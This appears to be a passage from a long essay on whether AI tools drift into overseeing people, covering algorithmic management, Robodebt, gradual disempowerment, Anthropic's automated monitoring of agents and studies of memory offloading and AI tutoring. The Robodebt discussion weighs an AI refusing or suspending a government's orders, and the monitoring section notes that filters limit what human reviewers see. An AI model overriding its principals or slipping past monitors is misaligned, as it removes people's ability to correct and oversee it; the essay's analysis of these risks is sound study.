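Other people may also refuse to treat an assistant's work as its user's own. Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, whose research Frankel describes, argue that people value the effort behind a sincere apology and may doubt an apology they suspect AI drafted. Even if the father of the bride carried his assistant everywhere and trusted it completely, his daughter might still wish he had written the speech himself.

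## The case that a helpful tool can become an overseer

In *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872, Samuel Butler describes a country whose people destroyed most of their machines after a scholar convinced them that machines were evolving faster than living things and would end up ruling them. Another scholar had answered that tools are extra limbs, so a man with a spade just has a longer forearm. His answer resembles the later view that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. The first scholar warned that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He thought people would keep feeding and improving machines because they benefited from it, until nobody could live without them, and that this could happen without the machines wanting power.

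An overseer is a system that directs, ranks or monitors people, or makes decisions for them, whereas a tool only does what they tell it to. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and conversation at the press of a button. They come to worship it. Each person knows how to look after one part, but nobody understands the whole, so nobody can repair it when it fails.

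In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. A school that buys a machine for marking multiple-choice tests, for instance, may start to teach what those tests can measure.

Coeckelbergh (2015), in *The tragedy of the master*, draws on Hegel's story of a master and a servant. The servant gains skill by working on the world, while the master only gives orders and comes to depend on him. Coeckelbergh argues that automation threatens to put people in the master's position rather than the servant's. They would still give the orders, but they would be vulnerable and cut off from the world the machines work on. Supervising a machine wouldn't help much, though repairing it would, because repair takes know-how. Coeckelbergh also questions the whole comparison, and an obvious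 weakness is that Hegel's servant is a person who wants recognition, whereas a scheduling program has no desires. Anyone who thinks such a program could become an overseer has to explain how it could do so without ambition.

### Six steps

Suppose Ruth manages a home-care agency whose forty carers help elderly people wash, dress and eat. She buys a program to plan their rounds.

| Step | At the agency | What drives it | What could stop it |
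|---|---|---|---|
| The tool carries out orders | Ruth enters the visits and the program draws a map | Cost: it saves her an hour a day | Nothing needs to |
| It advises | It suggests which carer should visit whom | Cost: its rotas use less petrol | Ruth makes her own plan first, then compares |
| Its advice becomes the default | Its rota goes out at six unless she changes it | Cost: checking takes time and seldom finds a mistake | Ruth has to approve the visits where a mistake would be dangerous |
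| Departing from it needs a justification | She has to type a reason for every change | Liability: the insurer reads the reasons after an accident | The agency protects staff who overrule it in good faith |
| It allocates, monitors and ranks | It sends carers their visits, times them and ranks them by punctuality | Competition from cheaper agencies, and lost skill, since Ruth no longer knows the rounds | Laws or union agreements limit monitoring, and Ruth still plans some rounds by hand |
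| People adjust their aims to what it measures | Carers cut conversations short, and Ruth starts to call punctual care good care | Competition: contracts and bonuses depend on the scores | The agency asks clients what they value and keeps the scores out of pay |

Ruth could sensibly take each of the first few steps without intending the last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about whole societies, where many reasonable choices to delegate can together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions.

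The third step gets harder to resist as the program improves. Suppose Ruth takes 3 minutes to check a visit. When the program gets 20 visits in 100 wrong, she spends 15 minutes on average to find each mistake. When it gets only one in 100 wrong, she spends five hours, and she'll probably stop looking. Stopping may be sensible if a typical mistake sends a carer on a longer route, but not if it leaves a diabetic client without insulin. She can save most of the time and avoid most of the danger by checking only the visits that involve medicine.

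Liability, by contrast, can make her follow advice she thinks is wrong. Suppose she wants a carer to stay longer with Mr Hall, a client who has seemed unsteady. If she keeps to the rota and he falls, she can say she did what the agency's system recommended. If she changes it and another client falls while waiting for the carer, she'll have to explain her decision. An employer could correct this imbalance by asking managers to justify following the system's advice as well as departing from it.

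The last step does the most damage to flourishing, which includes close relationships. A ten-minute chat may be the only conversation Mr Hall has that day, but it doesn't improve anyone's score. Once carers and managers think of good care as punctual care, they may not notice that anything is missing.

The sequence is not inevitable. Calculators have stayed at the first step for decades, and Ruth's program could stay at the second. The pressures toward the next step will be stronger in some workplaces than in others.

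### Algocracy

The same pressures affect governments. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. He intends the word to be neutral. Algorithms structure what people do in an algocracy, as prices do in a market and rules do in a bureaucracy. Algocracies can involve people to different degrees. A tax office's software might pick out suspects only when an official asks, issue summonses by itself while an official can step in, or leave officials out altogether.

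Danaher worries about legitimacy, which gives a public body the right to coerce people. He argues that a legitimate procedure has to let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He bases this on the philosopher David Estlund's argument that even if experts govern better, they can't rightly force people to obey for reasons those people can't understand.

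His example is Amazon's warehouses. People used to store books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's "chaotic storage" algorithm puts each item wherever there is room, so a novel may sit beside a kettle, and workers can find them only by following a route software has planned. The workers know the purpose is to save space and time, but no human could keep track of the barcodes.

Danaher argues that this rough understanding isn't enough where the state is involved, because citizens should be able to examine the factors that a system uses against them. He expects this to be difficult because trade secrets and security rules hide many systems, programmers often can't tell why a machine-learning program produced a result, and engineers build new algorithms on top of older ones until hardly anyone could trace the whole system.

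*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of officials' duties to the public. Australia's Robodebt scheme supports this reply, because it violated people's rights with a calculation anyone could follow.

From 2015, the Australian government used software to look for welfare overpayments. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would spread his 26,000 dollars across the year as 1,000 dollars a fortnight, including the fortnights in which he had reported earning nothing, and calculate a debt he didn't owe. He could clear the debt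 by finding old payslips, so the burden of proof had moved from the government to him.

In a 2019 court case the government conceded that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. A royal commission, a form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023. Officials had stopped making checks they used to make, which is the third step in Ruth's story, and welfare claimants faced the fourth, because they had to justify any departure from the software's figure. A clerk could have done the same unlawful sum by hand, but the software mattered because it let the government do it hundreds of thousands of times without paying anyone to look at the results.

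### Software as a manager

Algorithmic management is the use of algorithms to direct and assess workers. The best evidence of how common it is comes from AIM-WORK, a survey by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, that is representative of every EU country. Researchers questioned more than 70,000 workers in 2024 and 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. The Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software automatically sets the schedules of 24 percent of EU workers and assigns tasks to 21 percent. In Poland, it assigns tasks to 40 percent of workers.

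Monitoring is more common than direction. Automatic systems record the working hours of 37 percent of workers, track cards record when 36 percent enter and leave, and cameras monitor the work of 14 percent.

Very few workers are fully managed by software. The Joint Research Centre puts only 2 percent in its highest category, for people who experience strong forms of both monitoring and algorithmic management. Another 39 percent experience no monitoring or algorithmic management, because they use no digital tools or their tools don't monitor or direct them. Most of the rest are in a category that requires only one form of each, which would include a nurse who clocks in with a card and gets her shifts from a rota program.

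The figures also depend on the question asked. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, described in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, only 10 percent of workers said a computer program determined when they had to work. About 16 percent said one allocated their tasks and 17 percent said one monitored their performance, in each case at least to some extent. A worker whose manager edits a computer-made rota might reasonably answer yes to AIM-WORK's question about automatic allocation and no to Eurofound's.

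Both surveys show that software already does some of what the fifth step describes for a sizeable minority of European workers. Each survey covers only one period, so neither shows that those workplaces reached that point through the earlier steps. The systems needn't involve AI, since the Joint Research Centre counts any computer-programmed procedure. It also finds that workers tend to rate AI's effect on their work rather positively.

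### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious version of the argument, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is that humans could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People influence all three deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but also because none of them can run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence matters more and is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

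Firms serve people because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would shrink and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Humans might stay rich in absolute terms while controlling a falling share of resources. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Owning shares might not protect people, since the English landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite owning a great deal.

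Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a successful belief can be. If AI systems wrote, chose and passed on most ideas, that limit would weaken. As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Reports about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can make models from other companies behave like it. But people spread those reports because they found Sydney fascinating, so the case is weak evidence about a culture that no longer depends on people.

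Finally, states have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. South Korea and Taiwan educated their people for economic reasons when they were autocracies, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn them into democracies. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If machines also did the policing, the state would no longer depend on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

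Some writers compare governments funded by AI to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Rentier governments more often keep people loyal by giving them money than neglect them entirely, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Oil income therefore seems to help rulers avoid sharing power more than it takes power away from citizens who already have it. That is a reason to secure people's rights before AI revenue arrives, and the paper proposes that governments pass a tax on AI while they still have an incentive to do so.

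Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one of the three systems corrects another, it can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a state could prevent poverty by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

The argument relies on the large assumption that machines will become more competitive than humans in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If Mr Hall and millions of others still want human carers and can pay for them, wages won't disappear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, even though their work reflects human values less well, people could gradually lose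 influence while they still have jobs.

### The work that Claude "leads"

AI companies are likely to delegate work to AI quickly, because their staff know the tools best and their rivals are close behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September 2026, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

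"Leads" is level 4 on the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic used. The scale, made by a research group, runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90 percent of the work measured was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic drew the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The ratings were a self-assessment, in which Anthropic used its own models to rate their role in its work.

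These figures measure how much work people hand over to AI, not how much AI directs people. An employee who gives Claude a broad instruction and supervises the result is still giving the orders, so most of this delegation belongs to the first step, though the orders are much larger than those Ruth gives her map program.

The pressure is greatest on supervision. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours writing a program and a colleague spends two reviewing it, a fifth of the total. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, review takes two of the remaining three hours, and anyone who wants to go faster will try to shorten it next. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts the same pressure in government, where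 institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will try to remove it.

Software already does most of the monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic. About 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a human. Nobody could read them all, so filtering makes sense, but human reviewers can't catch problems in transcripts that the filter doesn't pass on. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its staff, which would let them test the filter.

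### Who is in charge, and who can stop

Many people will object that this argument blames the tool for what its owner does. Ruth's program ranks carers because her employer paid for a ranking, and Australian ministers and officials were responsible for Robodebt. Danaher answers that systems may grow too complex for even their designers to understand, and that if an elite does remain in control, its rule is hard to justify too. The second answer largely concedes the objection. For now the objection is mostly right, so carers who want better conditions should bargain with the agency and not worry about the software's intentions.

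But owners aren't entirely free either. If the agency's rivals cut their prices by timing every visit, it may lose its contracts unless it does the same. Regulation is an old remedy for this kind of market pressure. A law that limits the monitoring of all carers takes away the advantage of the agency that monitors most. Rival states have no legislature above them, so a government that fears falling behind in weapons or economic growth can't rely on such a law. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps.

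People can also take back what they have delegated, as Australia did when it stopped Robodebt. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by pointing out that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost effective influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

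People can have the authority to switch a system off and still be unable to manage without it. Ruth could cancel her program tonight, but forty carers would need a rota in the morning, and after five years of using the program, there might be nobody left who knows how to write one. Amazon's workers couldn't find the kettles without their system. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for what organisations build up when they save on labour by letting human abilities run down. A small agency can easily limit this debt by planning one round a month by hand, but a tax office that has dismissed its auditors will need years to train new ones, and may find it easier to keep a bad system.

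Some automated decisions are also fairer. Before the program arrived, Ruth may have given her friends the easy rounds. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases, and that members of a privileged majority may dislike it for that reason. Danaher doesn't fully accept this, because programmers can build the same biases into the software, but he thinks careful design could reduce them, so he doubts that it would be right to dismantle such systems. A carer who suffered from Ruth's favouritism has good reason to want the program to allocate rounds, but no reason to want it to be hard to overrule, because a published rule with an appeal to a human would also treat her fairly.

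### Whether good intentions would help

Suppose Ruth replaces the program with an AI system that serves carers and clients well, as it was designed to. It detects that Mr Hall is lonely and lengthens his visits, so the damage at the sixth step largely disappears. But the earlier steps become easier to take, because Ruth has better reasons to trust the system's advice and finds fewer mistakes when she checks it. When she overrules it, she will more often be wrong. She can end up more dependent on a helpful system than on a bad one, because a bad one would have given her reasons to keep control.

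Whether that matters depends partly on what makes a life good. A hedonist might be content as long as everyone at the agency was happier. Anyone who counts autonomy as part of flourishing would say Ruth and her carers had lost something, even if every rota was excellent.

Even if every AI system is well-meaning, the overall result may be bad. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests while each system does what its own users ask. For example, if two agencies each ask a well-meaning AI to keep the business solvent, both systems may recommend shorter visits that neither agency wanted.

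A well-meaning system could instead treat Ruth's control as part of what it should protect. It might ask for her plan before showing its own, or tell her when she hasn't changed a rota for months. This would slow the agency's drift toward letting the software decide, if she put up with the extra work and her employer could afford it. It wouldn't stop a rival agency from letting its own software decide.

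The case for giving AI scruples is stronger when the danger comes from its owner. Governments have always needed officials and soldiers who could refuse an order, and replacing them with perfectly obedient software would remove that protection. An AI system with good values might have refused to send out Robodebt's letters. But a system that can veto a government's decisions is closer to being an overseer, and citizens would have no remedy if it judged badly. It could instead raise the alarm and leave the decision to people, but government lawyers warned in 2014 that Robodebt's method might be unlawful, and the scheme still went ahead. It would be safer for the software to suspend the letters and refer the question to a court, which can overrule both the software and the government.

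## Whether memory and navigation aids weaken memory and navigation

Ruth may forget how to write a rota, and Thamus thought readers would stop practising their memory. Both worries depend on the idea that people lose an ability when a tool does the work for them. Psychologists were testing this idea for memory and navigation well before AI assistants existed.

Someone who saves her sister's number in her phone probably can't recite it, which means only that she never learned that number. It would be much worse if, after years of saving numbers, she could no longer learn one when she tried.

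### The Google effect

In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people read 40 trivia statements and type them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be erased recalled more of the statements later. Telling people to remember the statements made no clear difference.

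In another of their experiments, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with generic names such as "Facts". Participants remembered the right folder for 49 percent of the statements but could recall only 23 percent of the statements themselves. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people rely on a computer as they might rely on a spouse to remember birthdays, and remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. Psychologists call this transactive memory. The comparison was uneven, though, because the question about each folder mentioned the statement's topic, while participants had to recall the statements without that hint. A defender of the extended mind may see no loss here, provided the folders are always accessible.

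The name "Google effect" is misleading, since these participants weren't using the internet. *The Psychologist* pointed out that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same result.

The best-known failed replication of the paper concerns a different experiment, which didn't test recall. Sparrow and colleagues asked people hard trivia questions and then had them name the colour in which words appeared. People were slower with words like "Google", which suggested that the questions had made them think of the internet. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this in 2018 and didn't find the effect. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word several times and changed a task meant to keep participants' minds busy. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, corrected both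 points and analysed results from 89 people. After hard questions, they took 821 milliseconds on average to respond to internet words and 825 to other words. His data were about five times more likely if the effect didn't exist than if it did.

The finding about recall has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it in two experiments, but only when a practice round had shown participants that saving worked. When the practice round showed that saving was unreliable, people remembered saved and deleted statements about equally well.

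Single experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect than the meta-analysis *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), which pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and reported a moderate average effect. Some of the comparisons measured people's confidence in their own memory or their brain activity, so the average is a poor measure of the effect on recall. The individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, and Gong and Yang left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found no effect. They also conclude that North Americans are especially susceptible, even though they define positive numbers as stronger effects and report a negative coefficient for North America.

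### Less effort at study

In *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, Kelly and Risko (2022) tested why people remember less of what they have saved. Participants studied four lists of 20 words, typing each word into a file and moving on to the next when they were ready. For the first three lists, they could see the file during the memory test. Before the fourth list, Kelly and Risko warned half of them that they would not have the file for the test. The other half found out only when the test began.

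| | First experiment (90 people) | Replication (110 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall with the file, lists 1 to 3 | 97–98% | 98% |
| Recall without it, list 4, no warning | 24% | 26% |
| Recall without it, list 4, after a warning | 47% | 43% |
| Used a memory strategy on list 4, no warning | 40% | 27% |
| Used a memory strategy on list 4, after a warning | 82% | 55% |

In the first experiment, people who relied on the file scored 23 points lower than those who knew they would have to manage alone, a difference of about five words out of 20.

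The most likely reason is that they hadn't tried as hard. Participants who got the warning spent between half and three quarters of a second longer on each word than on the previous list, while the others hardly changed their pace. Warned participants were also more likely to use a strategy, such as making up a story that linked the words. Strategies accounted for 45 percent of the difference in recall in the first experiment and 37 percent in the second. But participants reported their strategies after the test, when they already knew how well they had done. The shock of finding the file gone may also explain some of the difference, by making it harder for people to recall words they had learned.

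If relying on a list saves people effort, it should weaken memory most where remembering takes effort. Earlier experiments by Kelly, Risko and their colleagues supported this. People who expected to have their list forgot more words from the beginning, which they would normally have rehearsed, than from the end. They still remembered the general theme and words that stood out. But *Reduced relational and item-specific processing* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025) found that trusting a list also weakened people's memory of how the items were related. So people who save the details in a list may not remember the gist.

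Wanting to learn can make up for much of the memory lost by relying on an aid. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people copied a pattern from a model on a screen. Some could look back at the model freely, while others faced a delay each time. Those with free access looked back 3.6 times per pattern on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They finished each pattern about six seconds sooner but later remembered slightly less of it. In another experiment, the researchers made people rely on the model as much as possible. Those who knew that a memory test was coming still remembered almost as much as people who had relied on the model less.

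Reminders have a similar effect on plans. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) had 320 students sort words from nonsense, a dull task, and asked them to press a key whenever certain words came up and then type a partner word. Some students had already seen reminders on the screen and expected to see them again. When interrupted before those words came up and asked what they were thinking about, these students mentioned the planned response in only about 15 percent of their answers, compared with about 40 percent among students who had no reminders. Students with a reminder on the screen succeeded 76 percent of the time, against 24 percent for students without one. When the expected reminder failed to appear, students succeeded only 15 percent of the time, against 29 percent for those who had never had reminders. Dupre and Ball call the evidence for that last difference equivocal, but the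 evidence that trusted reminders made people think less about the plan is much stronger.

### Photographs

Linda Henkel (2014), in *Point-and-Shoot Memories*, had students walk round a university art museum, photograph 15 objects and only look at 15 others. The next day they remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed, and fewer details of them. In a second experiment, when students zoomed in on part of an object, they remembered the whole object, including the parts outside the frame, as well as objects they had only looked at.

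Distraction probably explains the students' poorer memory better than reliance on the camera does. Using a camera takes attention away from the object, unless the photographer has to study it to zoom in. Julia Soares and Benjamin Storm found that taking photos impaired memory even when people knew they wouldn't be able to keep the photos (UC Santa Cruz, 2018), and people have no reason to rely on a photo they are about to lose.

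Attention can also explain why some people remember more when they have a camera. In *Photographic Memory* (2017), Alixandra Barasch, Kristin Diehl and colleagues let people choose what to photograph. People with cameras remembered more of what they saw and less of what they heard than people without them. A tourist looking for a good shot of a cathedral may therefore remember more of its windows and less of what the guide said about them. Henkel told her students what to photograph, so her result may not apply to people photographing things they like on holiday.

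### What saving makes room for

Saving information can also help people remember something else. Storm and Sean Stone (2015) asked students to study a list of words in one file and then another list in a second file. Sometimes the students saved the first file before opening the second, and sometimes they just closed it. They remembered more of the second list when they had saved the first file. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* reports that a second group of 48 students showed the same benefit, but only when they thought the saved file would still be there later.

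Words from the first list normally interfere with learning the second, but people who have saved the first list can stop holding it in mind. Scientific American also reported that saving didn't help when the first file contained only two words. This fits the explanation, because such a short list hardly interferes with learning another.

*Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) confirmed in three experiments that saving earlier material helps people learn new material, and extended the finding to learning movements. In one of the experiments, people also remembered less of the words they had saved. This trade-off is usually worthwhile if the file is safe and the new material is worth knowing. A student who saves last week's lecture notes before reading this week's chapter may learn the chapter better, but she will still need to revise the notes.

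Most of the time, people have their notes when they need them. Burnett and Richmond (2026), in *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*, found that offloading also narrows the differences between people on memory tasks. For example, someone with a poor memory who uses a good diary can keep appointments about as reliably as someone who remembers them unaided.

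### One list, or the ability to learn lists

These experiments show that people learn less of what they expect to look up. None shows that people become worse at learning, and Kelly and Risko's results suggest that they don't. All their participants relied on their files for three lists, but those warned that the fourth file would be missing worked harder and remembered nearly twice as much. Schooler and Storm's participants likewise stopped relying on the computer after seeing it fail.

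But all this happened within a single session, and an ability might take years to fade. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, searched specifically for evidence of harm and found that about three quarters of 565 studies had tested people only once. Testing someone once can't show whether their memory has declined or was always poor.

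Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, reports the suggestion that reminders may keep the brain from learning to remember on its own. This is plausible for memory strategies, which people learn through practice. Making up a story to link 20 words is a skill in Cash and colleagues' sense, and someone who never needs to do it may never get good at it. But a short period of unaided practice doesn't seem to help much. In Dupre and Ball's study, students who never had reminders remembered their planned responses no better in the second session than in the first.

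Children may have more to lose than adults because they are still acquiring these strategies. In *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing* (2026), children of 10 and 11 remembered as much as adults when both could use a written list. Children who expected the list but didn't get it recalled fewer words than children who had relied on their memories, and reported using fewer strategies. This result covers only that list, and researchers would have to follow such children for years to find out whether they grow up with fewer strategies.

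People could also become slower learners even if their ability to memorise stays intact. Storm told UC Santa Cruz that people who are used to Google recall things from memory less often, and so miss chances to build the mental frameworks that organise what they know. Someone who has looked up the French Revolution 30 times but remembers none of it has little to connect new facts to, so she will find a book about Napoleon harder to follow than someone who knows the main dates. Slower learning seems a more realistic worry than a general decline in memory, although the experiments with word lists don't test it.

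### Routes learned with GPS

Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008), in *Wayfinding with a GPS-based Mobile Navigation System*, compared three groups of people finding their way on foot along six routes. One group used a GPS device, another used a paper map, and the third walked each route with a guide before walking it alone. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than either of the other groups. They also pointed less accurately towards places on the route and drew poorer sketch maps than the guided group.

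That last comparison favours the people who had a guide, since they had already seen the route once. The GPS device was also an early model with a small screen. Someone using a modern phone would probably get lost less, but is unlikely to learn much more about the route, because spoken directions leave even less to work out. Aaron Gardony and colleagues argue in *Navigational Aids and Spatial Memory Impairment* (2015) that such aids also divide people's attention, so that they notice less of their surroundings. This resembles what happened to Henkel's students with their cameras.

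Like the word-list studies, these studies show what people failed to learn, in this case about particular places. They don't show that GPS users would learn a route worse than other people if they had to find it with a map.

### What taxi drivers' brains show

London taxi drivers have to learn roughly 25,000 streets to get a licence, which usually takes three or four years. Eleanor Maguire and colleagues (2000) scanned 16 licensed drivers and found that the back part of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, was larger in them than in other men. It was also larger in those who had driven a taxi for longer. This could mean that driving had changed their brains, or that men who already had such brains were more likely to become taxi drivers and stay in the job.

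Katherine Woollett and Maguire (2011) therefore followed people through the training. They tested 79 trainees and 31 people who weren't training, and found no relevant differences between them at the start. Three to four years later, the 39 trainees who had qualified had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus than before. The 20 who had failed and came back for testing did not, and neither did the people who hadn't trained. This is good evidence that learning a city changes an adult's brain.

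The trainees' results are much weaker evidence that GPS shrinks anyone's hippocampus. The trainees spent years on very hard study, and few people who now use a satnav would otherwise have memorised 25,000 streets. The brains of those who didn't train didn't noticeably change over the same period. The successful trainees also became worse than the others at one test of remembering a complicated drawing, so the training didn't improve every kind of spatial memory.

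Amir-Homayoun Javadi, Hugo Spiers and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 24 volunteers as they navigated a simulation of Soho in London. Activity in the hippocampus changed with the number of streets they could take next when they chose their own way, but not when they followed instructions. People following a satnav are therefore probably missing some of the practice they would otherwise get. The study doesn't show how much ordinary practice people need to keep their sense of direction.

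### Poor navigators and their satnavs

Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-guided Navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments without GPS. Those who had used GPS more over their lives were worse at forming a mental map and remembering landmarks. The environments were new to everyone, so differences in how well drivers knew particular roads can't explain the result.

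But people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. A woman who has always had a poor sense of direction might start using it at 20, while her sister never does. At 40, she would do worse than her sister on a navigation test even if 20 years of GPS use had had no effect on her.

Dahmani and Bohbot addressed this in two ways. They asked the drivers about their sense of direction, and heavy users didn't seem to have turned to GPS because they thought their sense of direction was poor. This evidence is useful only if people judge their own sense of direction accurately. They also retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply in spatial memory.

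Following people over time is the right approach, but 13 people is a very small sample. With a group this small, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true correlation, and one or two unusual drivers could produce it. The order of events is also still unclear. Someone whose memory starts to fail will probably use satnav more often, so the decline could cause the heavier use.

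A larger body of evidence has the same weakness. *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* (Laura Miola and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review and meta-analysis, found that people who use GPS more tend to know their surroundings somewhat less well and report a poorer sense of direction. Pooling many correlations gives a more precise estimate of the relationship, but it can't show which causes the other. Each could contribute to the other, as when someone with a poor sense of direction relies on GPS to avoid navigating and so never improves.

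A better test would randomly assign some drivers to go without GPS for a year and others to keep it, then ask both groups to learn their way around an unfamiliar town unaided. Until there are good results from such a test, drivers have reason to expect to get lost without GPS on roads they have only driven with it, but much less reason to think it has ruined their ability to learn those roads.

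## Whether people learn less when AI helps them

Researchers have not yet run a good randomized test of GPS with drivers, but they have run many such tests of AI assistants. They randomly assign people to practise something with or without an assistant, then take the assistant away and test everybody. Most of these experiments were short, so they are better evidence of how AI affects what people learn in an afternoon than of what years of using it would do to them.

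### A chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative of these experiments, run at a large high school in Turkey with nearly a thousand students in about fifty maths classes. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others used a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The rest used a tutor that ran on the same model but was instructed to ask students for their own work first and then give hints, never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct answer to each problem and a list of mistakes that teachers expected students to make.

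Each class had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's maths. A teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems with whatever help their class had. They then closed their books and laptops and took an exam in which every problem resembled one they had just practised. These are the average scores out of 100, after adjusting for differences such as students' earlier grades:

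| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group in practice but 17 percent lower in the exam, which students took without AI. Students with the tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice. Their scores fell the most in the exam, by 33 points, but only to about the textbook group's level. The margin of error runs from about 3 points below that group to 2 points above it, so the tutor may have done slight harm or slight good.

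Without the tutor group, the experiment would have shown only that one chatbot harmed learning. The tutor used the same model in the same school, so the harm must have come from the kind of help the plain chatbot gave. But the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers. When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it got only 51 percent right, so it may have taught students bad methods.

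An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* looked for signs that the chatbot's faulty reasoning had misled students. If it had, they should have done especially badly in the exam on the kinds of problem where the chatbot reasoned badly, but there was no clear evidence that they did. Most students were probably copying its answers. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and during practice they lost about as many marks to its arithmetic slips as to its faulty reasoning, although a student who was following the solution could have caught many of the slips.

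The students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought it had improved their exam results. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly cautions against treating the Turkish tutor as a success at teaching. The tutor avoided the chatbot's harm, but its students learned no more than they would have from a textbook.

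### Giving up sooner

The chatbot's mistakes don't fully explain the harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a newer model, GPT-5, and supplied it with the solution to every problem in advance. People still did worse once they could no longer use it.

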